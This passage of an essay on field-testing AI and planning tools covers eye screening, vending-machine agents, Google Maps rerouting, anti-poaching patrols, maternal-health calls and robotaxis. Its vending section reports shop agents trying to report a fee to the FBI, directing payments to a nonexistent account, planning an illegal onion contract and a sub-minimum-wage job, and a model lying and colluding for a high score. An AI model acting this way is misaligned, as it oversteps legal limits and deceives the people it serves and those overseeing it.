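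A test restricted to gradable images cannot show how often a model rejects images or how those rejections affect patients. If a model rejects a fifth of all images and is right about 95% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 76% of all images. The rejections may be a minor nuisance or a serious burden, depending on how far the patients live from the nearest specialist.

These problems can appear at small scale, and a visit to one clinic with a camera and a laptop might have exposed several of them. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* presents the fieldwork as part of the normal path from research to a useful product. That seems fair, since the observations came before national use.

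Later results were better. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed patients in Thailand's national screening programme while the system graded their images during the visit. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists who reviewed the images detected 84.8%. They correctly cleared 95.4% and 95.5% of healthy patients, respectively. The researchers still warned that a large programme has to take local conditions and clinic routines into account.

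*Risk Stratification for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Order Using Deep Learning* reports a test of planning rather than diagnosis, in which four Thai centres scheduled patients' next screening in order of predicted risk. The main measure was how many of the patients whose disease had progressed were in the first half of the queue. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the new order prevented any loss of sight, or how much the wait harmed patients whom the model had wrongly placed near the end.

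### From a simulated vending machine to a real shop

Running a shop is one of the few tasks for language-model agents that can be followed from simulation into the field and back. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each model a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged it $2 a day. The agent found suppliers, ordered stock by email and set prices. Another language model wrote the suppliers' replies and chose each product's reference price, normal sales and sensitivity to price. A formula then calculated the day's purchases, so the customers never spoke to the agent.

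Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's results were erratic. In its shortest run, it tried to stock goods that had not arrived, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, then helped Anthropic set up a small real shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Staff talked it into many discounts, including one for Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its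 customers.

Many of these losses began in conversations with customers, and the simulated customers could not converse. But the real shop was not a controlled retest, because the model and its tools had changed, no human ran a similar shop for comparison, and the customers were unusual in being employees of an AI company who enjoyed provoking a chatbot.

The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used newer models and better tools, and the agent had to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to three cities. Part of the improvement may have come from the customers, since Anthropic reports that staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Anthropic then gave the agent to reporters in *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, who were new to bargaining with it. They persuaded it to give away a PlayStation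 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

In the second phase, the agents also made plans that conflicted with laws the simulation had left out. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which US law has banned since 1958. After reports of theft, the shop agent offered an employee work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Colleagues stopped both plans.

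Andon Labs used some of this experience in its simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, which includes dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was turning $500 into an average of $15,515 over a simulated year. The simulation can also expose misconduct. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Claude Opus 5 lied and colluded while achieving a high score.

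Researchers can also validate the simulator. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) built one from six months of sales at 99 real machines and tested it on eight later weeks at 67 machines. It reproduced total sales to within 0.7%. Its weekly error for each machine was 47% of sales, compared with 56% for carrying forward the previous month's average. The test covered a later period but no new sites. The researchers also assumed how customers respond to prices and did not check this, so an agent that finds a very profitable price in the simulator may be exploiting that assumption.

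In *AutoVend*, five agents each managed 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. A simple restocking rule finished with 211,000. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it with 309,000, while the other four agents finished with 92,000 to 148,000. In one of the errors, an agent paid the 35-yuan fee to visit a machine just to add four items.

### Real businesses in 2026

In 2026, Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) recounts that the café's agent bought 120 eggs in its first week of ordering, although the kitchen had no stove. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. By November, customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the language model equalled or exceeded the café's takings, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café,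 still can't turn a profit* (2026).

Poor decisions may not be the only reason for the losses. *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, attributes the difficulty of both businesses partly to high rent and wages. In the simulation, the agent paid $2 a day for the machine and employed nobody. Without a human manager running the same premises for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the loss the agent caused.

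The newest test has a similar limit. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money by the end of that time. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that did nothing would have ranked higher. Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either, and a longer trial could change the ranking.

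The San Francisco shop has had the most direct effect on a person. Its agent hired two full-time workers and later recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). The vending simulations have no employees, so they could not have tested how an agent handles such a case. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, describes the shop's staff as content although the shop loses money. But Andon Labs employs them itself and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports, and a business that depended on the agent's profits could not easily do the same.

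## Controlled trials in the field

In a controlled trial, researchers change something for some people or on some days, leave it as it was for others, and compare the two. Retests on old records lack this comparison.

Researchers usually choose at random who gets the change. Suppose a school district lets schools volunteer for new bus routes, and the volunteers' buses are then late less often than the others. The new routes may be the reason, but schools with good dispatchers may also have been more likely to volunteer. If the district chooses the schools at random instead, the two groups will differ at the start only by chance, even in things nobody recorded, and statisticians can calculate how large those differences are likely to be.

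### When users affect one another

Comparing individuals works only if treating one person does not change anyone else's results. Drivers on a busy road do not meet this condition. In an invented example, 1,000 drivers use a highway that takes $20 + x/50$ minutes when it carries $x$ cars, so each trip takes 40 minutes. A detour always takes 40 minutes. A navigation app sends 100 randomly chosen drivers on the detour, which cuts the highway trip to 38 minutes.

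The app made nobody's trip longer and saved 900 drivers two minutes each, but all 900 were in the control group. A researcher who compares the two groups will therefore find that the app's drivers took 40 minutes and the others 38, and will wrongly conclude that the app adds two minutes to a trip. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) deals with the same bias on computer networks, where data streams compete for the same links.

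In a switchback trial, researchers avoid this by turning the change on for everyone in the area, then off, and comparing the periods. In the example, the average trip takes 38.2 minutes with the app and 40 without it, so the researcher correctly finds a saving of 1.8 minutes. According to *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023), the method relies on the extra congestion from each customer fading fairly quickly. If each period is long enough, nearly all the effects of the change fall within it.

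Some effects may still carry over from one period to the next. A driver who finds a pleasant detour on Monday may take it again on Tuesday, when the app is back to normal. Making the periods longer reduces this problem but leaves fewer of them to compare. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* explains that analysts usually assume everything within a period is connected, so each period counts as roughly one observation no matter how many people it includes.

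A city-wide trial therefore has far less data than its millions of trips suggest. Six months contain about 130 weekdays, or 65 with the change and 65 without. If a city's average speed varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2%, the standard error of the difference is

$$2\% \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{65}+\frac{1}{65}} \approx 0.35\%$$

A trial in one city could detect a 2% increase in speed, but could not distinguish a 0.35% increase from noise. Averaging the results from ten independent cities reduces the standard error to about 0.11%.

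### Google's experiment in ten US cities

Google used this design to test whether its Maps app could relieve congestion by spreading traffic out. *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions* reported the results in *Nature Cities* in June 2026, and Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe the experiment for Google Research in *The power of collaboration*. For six months, Google alternated between the normal routing and a modified version on consecutive days. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation gives each weekday the modified version every other week.

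In each city, the researchers selected about 100 congested road segments. On treatment days, the software added a penalty to those segments when comparing routes, which made it less likely to recommend them. If the quickest route took 20 minutes through a bottleneck and another took 20 and a half, a small penalty was enough to make the app recommend the other. The alternative had to have a similar travel time and use similar types of road. The experiment changed the recommendations for under 2% of the trips that Google observed.

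Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1.0%. A gain on those segments alone could mean the congestion had moved elsewhere. Arora and Kreidieh therefore also report speeds across all affected segments, including those that gained traffic. These rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at the busiest times. On a stretch that normally takes ten minutes, a 2% increase saves about 12 seconds and a 0.35% increase saves about two.

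The effect was larger where Google targeted highways. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026), quoting the news site SFGate, gives an increase of about 4.6% in cities such as Los Angeles. The reported climate benefit is less clear, since Google mentions potential savings of thousands of tons of carbon dioxide per city per year, while SFGate puts the saving at about 1,000 tonnes a year, or the emissions of some 200 vehicles.

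These improvements are small, but they were achieved on real roads with a change that costs little, and they show that an idea from traffic theory worked in the field. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA who took no part in the study, told SFGate that the study was "a pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea".

A permanent version might work less well. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that if rerouting is too successful, more people will start driving and the gain will disappear, which he said is why the team "only operated at the margin". The switchback design cannot measure that response, because the app went back to normal after each treatment day, so commuters had no lasting improvement to rely on. The trial also changed only 2% of trips, so it does not show what would happen at a much larger share. In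 simulations of navigation apps, early savings can shrink or reverse as that share grows.

The people who live beside the alternative routes may also see the result differently. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly on the edge of the region. Suppose 200 cars leave a highway that carries 20,000 in a morning, reducing its traffic by 1%. If all 200 take one street that normally carries 400 cars, traffic there rises by 50%, and if they divide evenly among ten such streets, it rises by 5% on each. Speeds could remain good on all of these streets even though more cars pass people's homes.

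Google's rule about similar types of road should discourage the app from swapping a highway for a residential street. But the app could still move traffic from one main road to another that has a school beside it. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds, travel times and fuel use, but give no figures for noise, crashes or residents' opinions. Researchers could follow up by counting crashes and measuring noise on the roads that gained traffic, and by asking residents what they had noticed. Crashes are rare, though, so even six months in ten cities might not be enough to detect a small increase.

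Google also designed the change, chose the roads, ran the app and helped to analyse the results. This does not make the figures wrong, and Berkeley researchers took part, but no outside group can repeat the experiment without Google's cooperation because only Google can change what Google Maps recommends. SFGate asked whether the company had informed the city authorities or the drivers, and Google declined to comment. Drivers could ignore the suggested route, but residents had no way to opt out.

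### Patrol routes through lakes and up cliffs

The Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, or PAWS, plans patrols against poachers, many of whom catch animals with wire snares. Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016), in *Deploying PAWS*, describe its first field trials. The original version divided a park into a grid of cells and treated patrolling as a game. Rangers choose how often to visit each cell, and poachers watch them and decide where to set snares. The probability that a poacher picks cell $i$ is

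$$q_i = \frac{e^{w_1c_i + w_2R_i + w_3P_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_1c_j + w_2R_j + w_3P_j}}$$

Here $c_i$ is the chance that rangers cover the cell, $R_i$ is the poacher's reward, which depends on how many animals live there, and $P_i$ is the penalty if rangers are present. The weights $w$ come from data on how people behave. The formula allows for imperfect choices by poachers, an advance on models that assumed perfect ones, but it leaves out hills and water.

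The researchers tried this version for three days in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2014, then on a four-day patrol in a Malaysian forest that November. One route in Uganda led straight across a body of water, so the rangers walked along the shore. In Malaysia, the software's route went north up terrain so steep that the patrol turned northwest instead. Fang and colleagues write that the severity of this problem was "completely unanticipated".

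The trial exposed the problem by giving the plan to people who had to carry it out, but the team should not have needed a patrol to find it. The rangers knew they could not walk across a lake, and the contour lines the team later used could have shown which slopes were too steep.

The first version also produced patrol plans that no team could carry out. Suppose a team has a base camp in one cell and time to visit only one of the three surrounding cells each day. A plan that puts rangers in each outer cell on half of all days would require one and a half visits a day. In any feasible plan, the camp's cell must get at least as much coverage as the other three together, because every route starts there.

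The research team joined local rangers on patrol and then rebuilt the planner. They divided the land into 50-metre squares and drew a "street map" of ridgelines, streams and river banks, which animals, poachers and rangers all prefer to follow. The new planner measures effort as well as distance. On gentle slopes, each kilometre of ascent counts as an extra eight kilometres on the flat, so a two-kilometre walk with a 500-metre climb counts as six. The planner rules out slopes steeper than 30 degrees. Each daily route must start and end at the base camp and be no longer than the equivalent of ten flat kilometres.

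Rangers in Malaysia mostly followed the new routes. They found 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre over 130 kilometres, compared with 0.57 over 625 kilometres of earlier patrols. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The fact that the rangers could walk the routes is better evidence for the redesign.

### Testing the poaching forecasts

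The developers ran field tests to see whether the software could predict where poaching was likely. Over eight months, they sent rangers in Queen Elizabeth park to 27 areas with high or low predicted risk, according to *AI for Social Impact* (2020). *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports later tests in two more protected areas, Murchison Falls in Uganda and Srepok in Cambodia. The researchers selected places that rangers had seldom patrolled, so the model could not score well by repeating old patrol patterns. They did not tell the rangers which places had high predicted risk.

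The table shows in how many of the one-kilometre squares that they patrolled the rangers found poaching activity.

| Test | High predicted risk | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Uganda, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Cambodia, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 |
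| Cambodia, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | none |

The model ranked the risk groups correctly in all four tests, but the Ugandan results are weaker evidence than they appear because rangers there walked much further in the high-risk squares, and a longer search finds more snares. The rangers may have walked further there because they already knew which areas deserved attention. In the first Ugandan test, they found poaching in 8 squares per 100 kilometres walked in the high-risk group, and in 16 per 100 kilometres in each of the other two groups. This measure is flawed because a square counts only once however long rangers search it, but it does mean that this test alone gives little support to the model.

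The Cambodian tests are more convincing. Rangers found nothing over 84 kilometres in the low-risk squares in the first test and 89 in the second, but made 21 finds over 175 kilometres in the high-risk squares. In laboratory tests on past dry seasons in Srepok, the model had been only moderately good, with an average AUC of 0.76, but that was enough for a useful result in the field.

Rangers in Srepok also removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, when two or three hundred was typical. This result is less reliable because no comparison group patrolled in the usual way, and the sanctuary had more than doubled its ranger force between 2016 and 2018. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* makes a similar criticism of the first test in Queen Elizabeth park, which compared one month of patrols with historical averages. The rangers' skill matters too. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes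 a ranger in Cambodia who spotted a leopard snare in the brush while riding a motorbike.

None of these tests measured whether PAWS reduces poaching. Poachers may replace the snares that rangers remove, or move to another part of the park. Randomly assigning planning methods to neighbouring sectors would not settle the question, because poachers displaced from one sector might set snares in the next. Researchers would have to compare whole parks, or switch entire parks between planning methods for periods long enough that snares left from one period do not distort the results of the next.

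The tests also don't show how the patrols affect people who live near a park. The patrol model gives rangers one point for every poaching attempt they thwart and has no term for villagers they stop by mistake. In Malaysia, rangers recorded signs of human activity, including a cigarette lighter and marks on a tree, that either a poacher or someone gathering forest plants might have left. A trial could record how often rangers stop or search people, how many of those people had broken a rule, and whether anyone other than a ranger hears complaints. Park managers should ask nearby villages how they use the forest before sending more patrols there.

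### Phone calls to mothers in India

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends short recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. About 90% of the women live below the international poverty line, and roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone women to encourage them or sort out a problem, but there are too few workers to call everyone. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews the five-year project that produced SAHELI ("female friend" in Hindi), a system for choosing whom to call.

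The software counts a woman as engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. It predicts how likely she is to be engaged the following week, with and without a call. Suppose Asha has a 10% chance of listening without a call and 15% with one, while Meena's chances are 40% and 70%. Asha is more likely to drop out, but a call would raise Meena's chance of listening by 30 percentage points, six times as much as it would raise Asha's.

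A call can also matter in later weeks, so the software ranks the women by a quantity called the Whittle index:

$$W(s) = \inf\{\lambda : Q_\lambda(s,\text{no call}) = Q_\lambda(s,\text{call})\}$$

$Q_\lambda$ is the total reward the planner can expect from a woman in state $s$, now and later, if each week without a call earns a bonus of $\lambda$. The index is the smallest bonus that makes skipping the call as good as making it. A high index means a call is worth a lot, so the health workers phone the women with the highest indexes.

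Randomizing individuals makes sense here because a call to one woman will seldom affect whether another listens. *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes the design of the first large trial, which began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups and lasted seven weeks. In one group the algorithm chose whom to call, in another the staff called women in order of enrolment, and the third got no calls from ARMMAN. The callers did not know which group a woman belonged to.

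The researchers counted "engagement drops", the weeks of listening that a group lost compared with its starting level. The group without calls had 1,944. The algorithm's group had 32% fewer, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.044$), while the group called in order of enrolment had 5% fewer. The enrolment-order group is needed to separate the benefit of the algorithm from the benefit of phoning people at all. The algorithm's group had 28% fewer drops than the enrolment-order group, but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level ($p = 0.098$).

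The effect was also smaller than the percentages suggest. The 32% reduction amounts to about 620 extra weeks of listening among some 7,700 women, or one week for every 12 women.

Two follow-up studies in January and May 2022, which used a model trained on different data, did not repeat the success. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) reports that the reductions were not significant. ARMMAN put the system into regular use in April 2022, between the two studies. In their review, Verma and colleagues give the results of the 2021 trial but not those of the follow-ups.

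A later trial compared two ways of training the model. The original method trains it to predict listening as accurately as possible, then uses the predictions to rank the women. Decision-focused learning instead adjusts the model so that the final call list performs well on past data, even if some predictions become less accurate. The researchers randomly assigned 9,000 women to three equal groups, and in two of them health workers made 300 calls a week for six weeks. Compared with no calls, the decision-focused model reduced engagement drops by 31%, and the original method by 10%.

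Dividing the weeks of listening saved by the number of calls puts the two trials on a similar footing.

| Trial and method | Calls | Weeks of listening saved | Weeks saved per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, order of enrolment | about 1,575 | 101 | 0.06 |
| 2021, original algorithm | about 1,575 | 622 | 0.39 |
| Later trial, original algorithm | 1,800 | 181 | 0.10 |
| Later trial, decision-focused | 1,800 | 560 | 0.31 |

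The original method achieved only about a quarter as much per call in the later trial as in 2021. Some decline is natural because staff called a larger share of the women, but together with the 2022 studies, the drop suggests that the first result was unusually good. The later trial also shows that the model with the best predictions may not produce the best plan, which is hard to discover by testing accuracy alone.

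Listening is useful only if it improves health, so in a further study of 34,453 women, interviewers phoned women the algorithm had picked, only some of whom had received a call from a health worker, and completed 1,554 interviews. Average scores for still taking calcium after the birth were 0.306 with health worker calls and 0.244 without ($p = 0.041$), and women who had received these calls were also better at recalling their baby's weight ($p = 0.008$). For iron tablets, the scores were 0.283 and 0.234. Verma and colleagues describe this difference as significant too, although its $p$-value is 0.098.

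The survey also covered other health topics, and a few good results are more likely to arise by chance when there are many questions. The answers are also self-reported. The algorithm chose the women in both groups, so the study tests whether a call helps such women, not whether the algorithm chose better than a simple rule would have.

Verma and colleagues report that the system reached more than 350,000 mothers before the project ended in 2025. It is one of the few planning tools that have been tested in several randomized trials and used regularly for years, and on balance the trials suggest that it increased listening. Its objective creates an ethical problem, because software that maximises listening will favour Meena over Asha even if Asha has a more dangerous pregnancy. ARMMAN could reserve some calls for women at high medical risk, though this would somewhat reduce total listening.

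### Why willing pilot sites mislead

Even a perfect trial measures a tool's effects only at the site where it took place. Organisations that agree to a trial often differ from those that adopt the tool later. If that difference affects the results, researchers call the error site-selection bias.

Suppose new routing software would save 10 buses in each of 20 well-run school districts and 2 buses in each of 80 others. The average saving is 3.6. Half of the well-run districts volunteer for a pilot, but only 5% of the others do, which makes 10 districts of the first kind and 4 of the second. The pilots save an average of 7.7 buses, and the remaining 86 districts can expect 2.9. In general, the error is

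$$E[\tau \mid D=1] - E[\tau] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau, D)}{P(D=1)}$$

where $\tau$ is a site's true benefit and $D$ is 1 if the site volunteers. Measuring the 14 pilots more precisely would not reduce it.

The best measurement of this bias comes from a home energy programme, not a planning tool. The company Opower mailed households letters with tips on saving energy and a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) uses results from 111 randomized trials of these letters, covering 8.6 million American households. Few other programmes have enough trials to compare early sites with late ones.

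In the first ten sites, the letters cut electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households there to predict the savings in the next 101 sites, using two methods to adjust for differences between customers. Savings in those later sites averaged 1.26%. One prediction was too high by 0.41 percentage points, about a third of the average savings, and the other by 0.66 points, about half. For a national programme, that error would be worth $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year.

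The adjustment made one of the predictions worse. Homes with electric heating responded more strongly to the letters, and the later sites had more of these homes, so the method predicted larger savings there. The later sites also differed in ways that the household data did not capture.

Allcott traces the bias to several causes. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Many utilities started with the households that used the most electricity, which could save more, and added the others later. Investor-owned utilities tended to join late and achieved smaller savings, perhaps because their customers paid less attention to letters from them. The bias can arise without bad faith, since starting where a programme works best is a sensible use of a limited budget.

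In medicine the same pattern can lead to deaths. Two large trials in the 1990s found that an operation to clear the neck artery was relatively effective, but the trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation then nearly doubled. A study that Allcott cites found higher mortality at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients.

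Selection can also work in the opposite direction. An innovative organisation may already have solved the problems that a new tool addresses, leaving the tool less to improve there than elsewhere.

Google chose its ten cities partly because they were congested and had data to check the results, so a city with emptier roads may not see the same 2% gain. ARMMAN worked with its research partners for five years, and a charity that only installs the software may not get the same help when something breaks.

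Allcott still found that, for the Opower letters, randomized trials at other sites predicted a site's savings better than non-randomized estimates from the site itself. But even 111 trials may not allow an unbiased forecast for the whole country, because the utilities that had joined still differed from those that had not. An agency that plans to use a tool everywhere can avoid much of this problem by choosing its pilot sites at random from the full list of offices, including those that would rather wait. If some refuse, it should record which ones and why, since their reasons may be the first evidence of where the tool will work poorly.

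## Observation of navigation apps and robotaxis in daily use

A controlled trial covers the places that agreed to take part and ends on a set date. Researchers and officials who observe a service in daily use can also learn about rare events and about harms to people outside any trial, but they usually cannot tell what would have happened without the service. Much of the evidence on navigation apps and robotaxis (driverless taxis) is observational and comes from news reports, court cases, company filings and public hearings.

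### Ninety news stories

In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) collected news reports that mentioned navigation technology as a cause of local traffic trouble. They screened 3,052 articles, found 333 relevant ones, and kept 90 after removing duplicates, opinion pieces and general overviews. The 90 articles appeared between 2010 and 2023, 50 of them in the United Kingdom and 29 in the United States. Many of the articles described more than one problem.

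| Problem | Articles (of 90) |
|---|---|
| Congestion | 34 |
| Heavy lorries on unsuitable roads | 21 |
| Drivers breaking traffic laws | 16 |
| Worries about safety | 14 |
| Daily inconvenience | 13 |
| Damage to roads or property | 11 |
| Crashes | 9 |
| Noise and air pollution | 8 |

Fifty-nine of the articles reported complaints that apps sent drivers from main roads onto residential streets or shortcuts. A student in New Jersey was late for class because traffic had blocked in a car parked outside the house. A lorry following a navigation system got stuck on a railway line in the English village of East Farleigh.

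These counts measure newspaper coverage rather than how often each problem occurs. If an app moves traffic from one street to another, the residents of the first street have no reason to call a reporter. Schade and colleagues acknowledge that they searched mostly English-speaking countries, that some articles echoed one another, and that one much-reported town may have biased the collection. They also left out stories about shortcut traffic that did not mention navigation technology, although it may have contributed to that traffic too.

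The collection includes only articles that name navigation technology as a cause, so it cannot be used to test whether the technology was to blame. One of the articles reports that in Britain, pedestrians are 17% more likely to be killed or seriously injured per vehicle mile on minor roads than on major roads. That is a good reason to worry about apps that move cars onto minor roads, but the figure does not measure how many cars the apps have moved.

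The articles also describe 32 attempts to solve the problem, 26 by governments and six by residents. Governments reported success with 19 of theirs, or 73%. (The paper prints 59%, which is 19 out of all 32.) Residents put up homemade signs, asked for their streets to be taken off the map, and reported accidents that had not happened, but only one of their attempts succeeded. Success here means success as reported in an article, and a reporter who visits one street may not notice that the traffic has moved to the next.

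### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, a New Jersey borough about a mile from the George Washington Bridge into New York, is a widely reported case. Drivers had used it as a detour for decades. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief, Tom Rowe, said that apps such as Waze had begun to send thousands of cars a day through the borough, which had 18 police officers. Residents had reason to fear heavy traffic. More than 140,000 vehicles crossed the bridge each day, and trouble there quickly spread to the surrounding towns. On a day in 2014 when this happened, the Butler Eagle reports, a school bus in Leonia struck and dragged a woman, who later died.

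In January 2018 the borough barred non-residents from about 60 side streets for nine hours every day. Rowe also persuaded navigation companies to mark the streets as restricted in their apps, and Daily Voice reports that this worked. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) likewise describes calmer streets, but it also reports that shops lost customers, parents said they were stopped on the way to school, and residents found it hard to have visitors. Within weeks, the borough was preparing less forbidding signs to reassure customers, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018).

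The borough's attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the ban, which is hard to reconcile with the parents' complaints. If the attorney was right, the signs and the changes to the apps must have calmed the streets without the police, which would suggest that the apps had caused much of the traffic. But the signs and the app changes took effect together, and none of these reports gives traffic counts from before and after. A switchback trial of the app restrictions, with the signs left in place, could separate the two effects.

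Jacqueline Rosa, a commuter from nearby Edgewater, sued Leonia, accusing it of violating the public's freedom to travel and failing to consult the state, according to Planetizen's *Road Closures and Lawsuits* (2018). The Associated Press' *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers* reports that a judge struck down the ordinances in August 2018 because the borough lacked the state's permission. The judge reasoned that the closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, as a later opinion from the New Jersey Courts explains. Leonia passed revised ordinances in September. In October the judge told it to cover its signs and stop enforcing the restrictions, according to The Press Group's *Englewood ‘In Limbo’ as Leonia Street Fight Continues*.

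An appeals court then ruled for the borough, finding that the state had not investigated properly before it declared the restrictions invalid, according to CBS News' *Leonia Wins Appeal In Legal Battle Over Restricting Traffic On Residential Streets*. But in October 2020 the state's transportation commissioner rejected the revised ordinances in an 18-page decision, and Leonia appealed again. New Jersey Courts' *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022) shows that this appeal was still before the judges in February 2022, four years after the signs went up.

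### Public streets and private shortcuts

The 2018 ruling was about who had to approve the closures. It did not settle whether drivers should be free to use a quiet street as a shortcut, and both sides have a reasonable case.

The streets are public, and Rosa drove through Leonia every day to get home. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*, the sociologist Antoine Courmont points out that navigation apps do nothing illegal and only extend an old habit of taking shortcuts. The apps can also benefit people who don't use them. Google's ten-city experiment slightly raised speeds on the affected roads, and Cornacchia and colleagues found in simulations that the first app users reduced a city's emissions.

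However, a shortcut burdens residents much less when a few locals know it than when an app recommends it to thousands of strangers. Residents also have little say. Trémuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people, lies beside an often congested expressway. Its mayor told AlgorithmWatch that the apps send cars and lorries through the centre as soon as the expressway slows down, and that the town had tried without success to reach some of the companies. The extra traffic is an ethical problem as well as a nuisance because residents have no effective way to object.

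Barring drivers according to where they live is a crude solution. *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (Rutgers Bloustein School, 2018) reports that Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested narrower streets, traffic diverters and one-way systems. These measures lengthen the trip along local roads, so the apps stop recommending that route. They treat all drivers alike, but they slow down residents too. Courmont adds that some French towns are afraid of pushing the traffic onto neighbouring towns.

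Sometimes the cause is an outdated map. In Rungis, near Paris, a volunteer editor for Waze found that the app's road categories did not reflect a new bypass. Six months after the town and the editor started working together, some residents and shopkeepers saw an improvement and others saw none. A French decree of August 2022 is meant to spare small towns from negotiating with each company separately. It lets authorities record in a national database which roads should not serve as relief routes, and app companies can consult the database.

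### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, failed far more suddenly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send advice but do not take over the driving, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains, and the car normally then proceeds by itself.

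For most of the day this worked. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) gives the sequence of events in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Some signals failed as early as noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual level, and answers took longer than normal. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still off.

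According to the city's account, published by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City officials also said Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

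SFCTA also writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled, which cannot be right, because only 829 of the company's cars were in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 pm. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, about two per car, so SFCTA's figure counts stops rather than cars. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The remaining 4% is consistent with the city's 63 retrievals.

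Even 1,593 may overstate the number of stops that the dark signals caused, since Waymo notes that the total includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers. The count also does not show how long each stop lasted, and a car that waits two minutes does much less harm than one that waits forty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company called the number a trade secret at a state hearing, three weeks before publishing it. At a city hearing in March, Waymo still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

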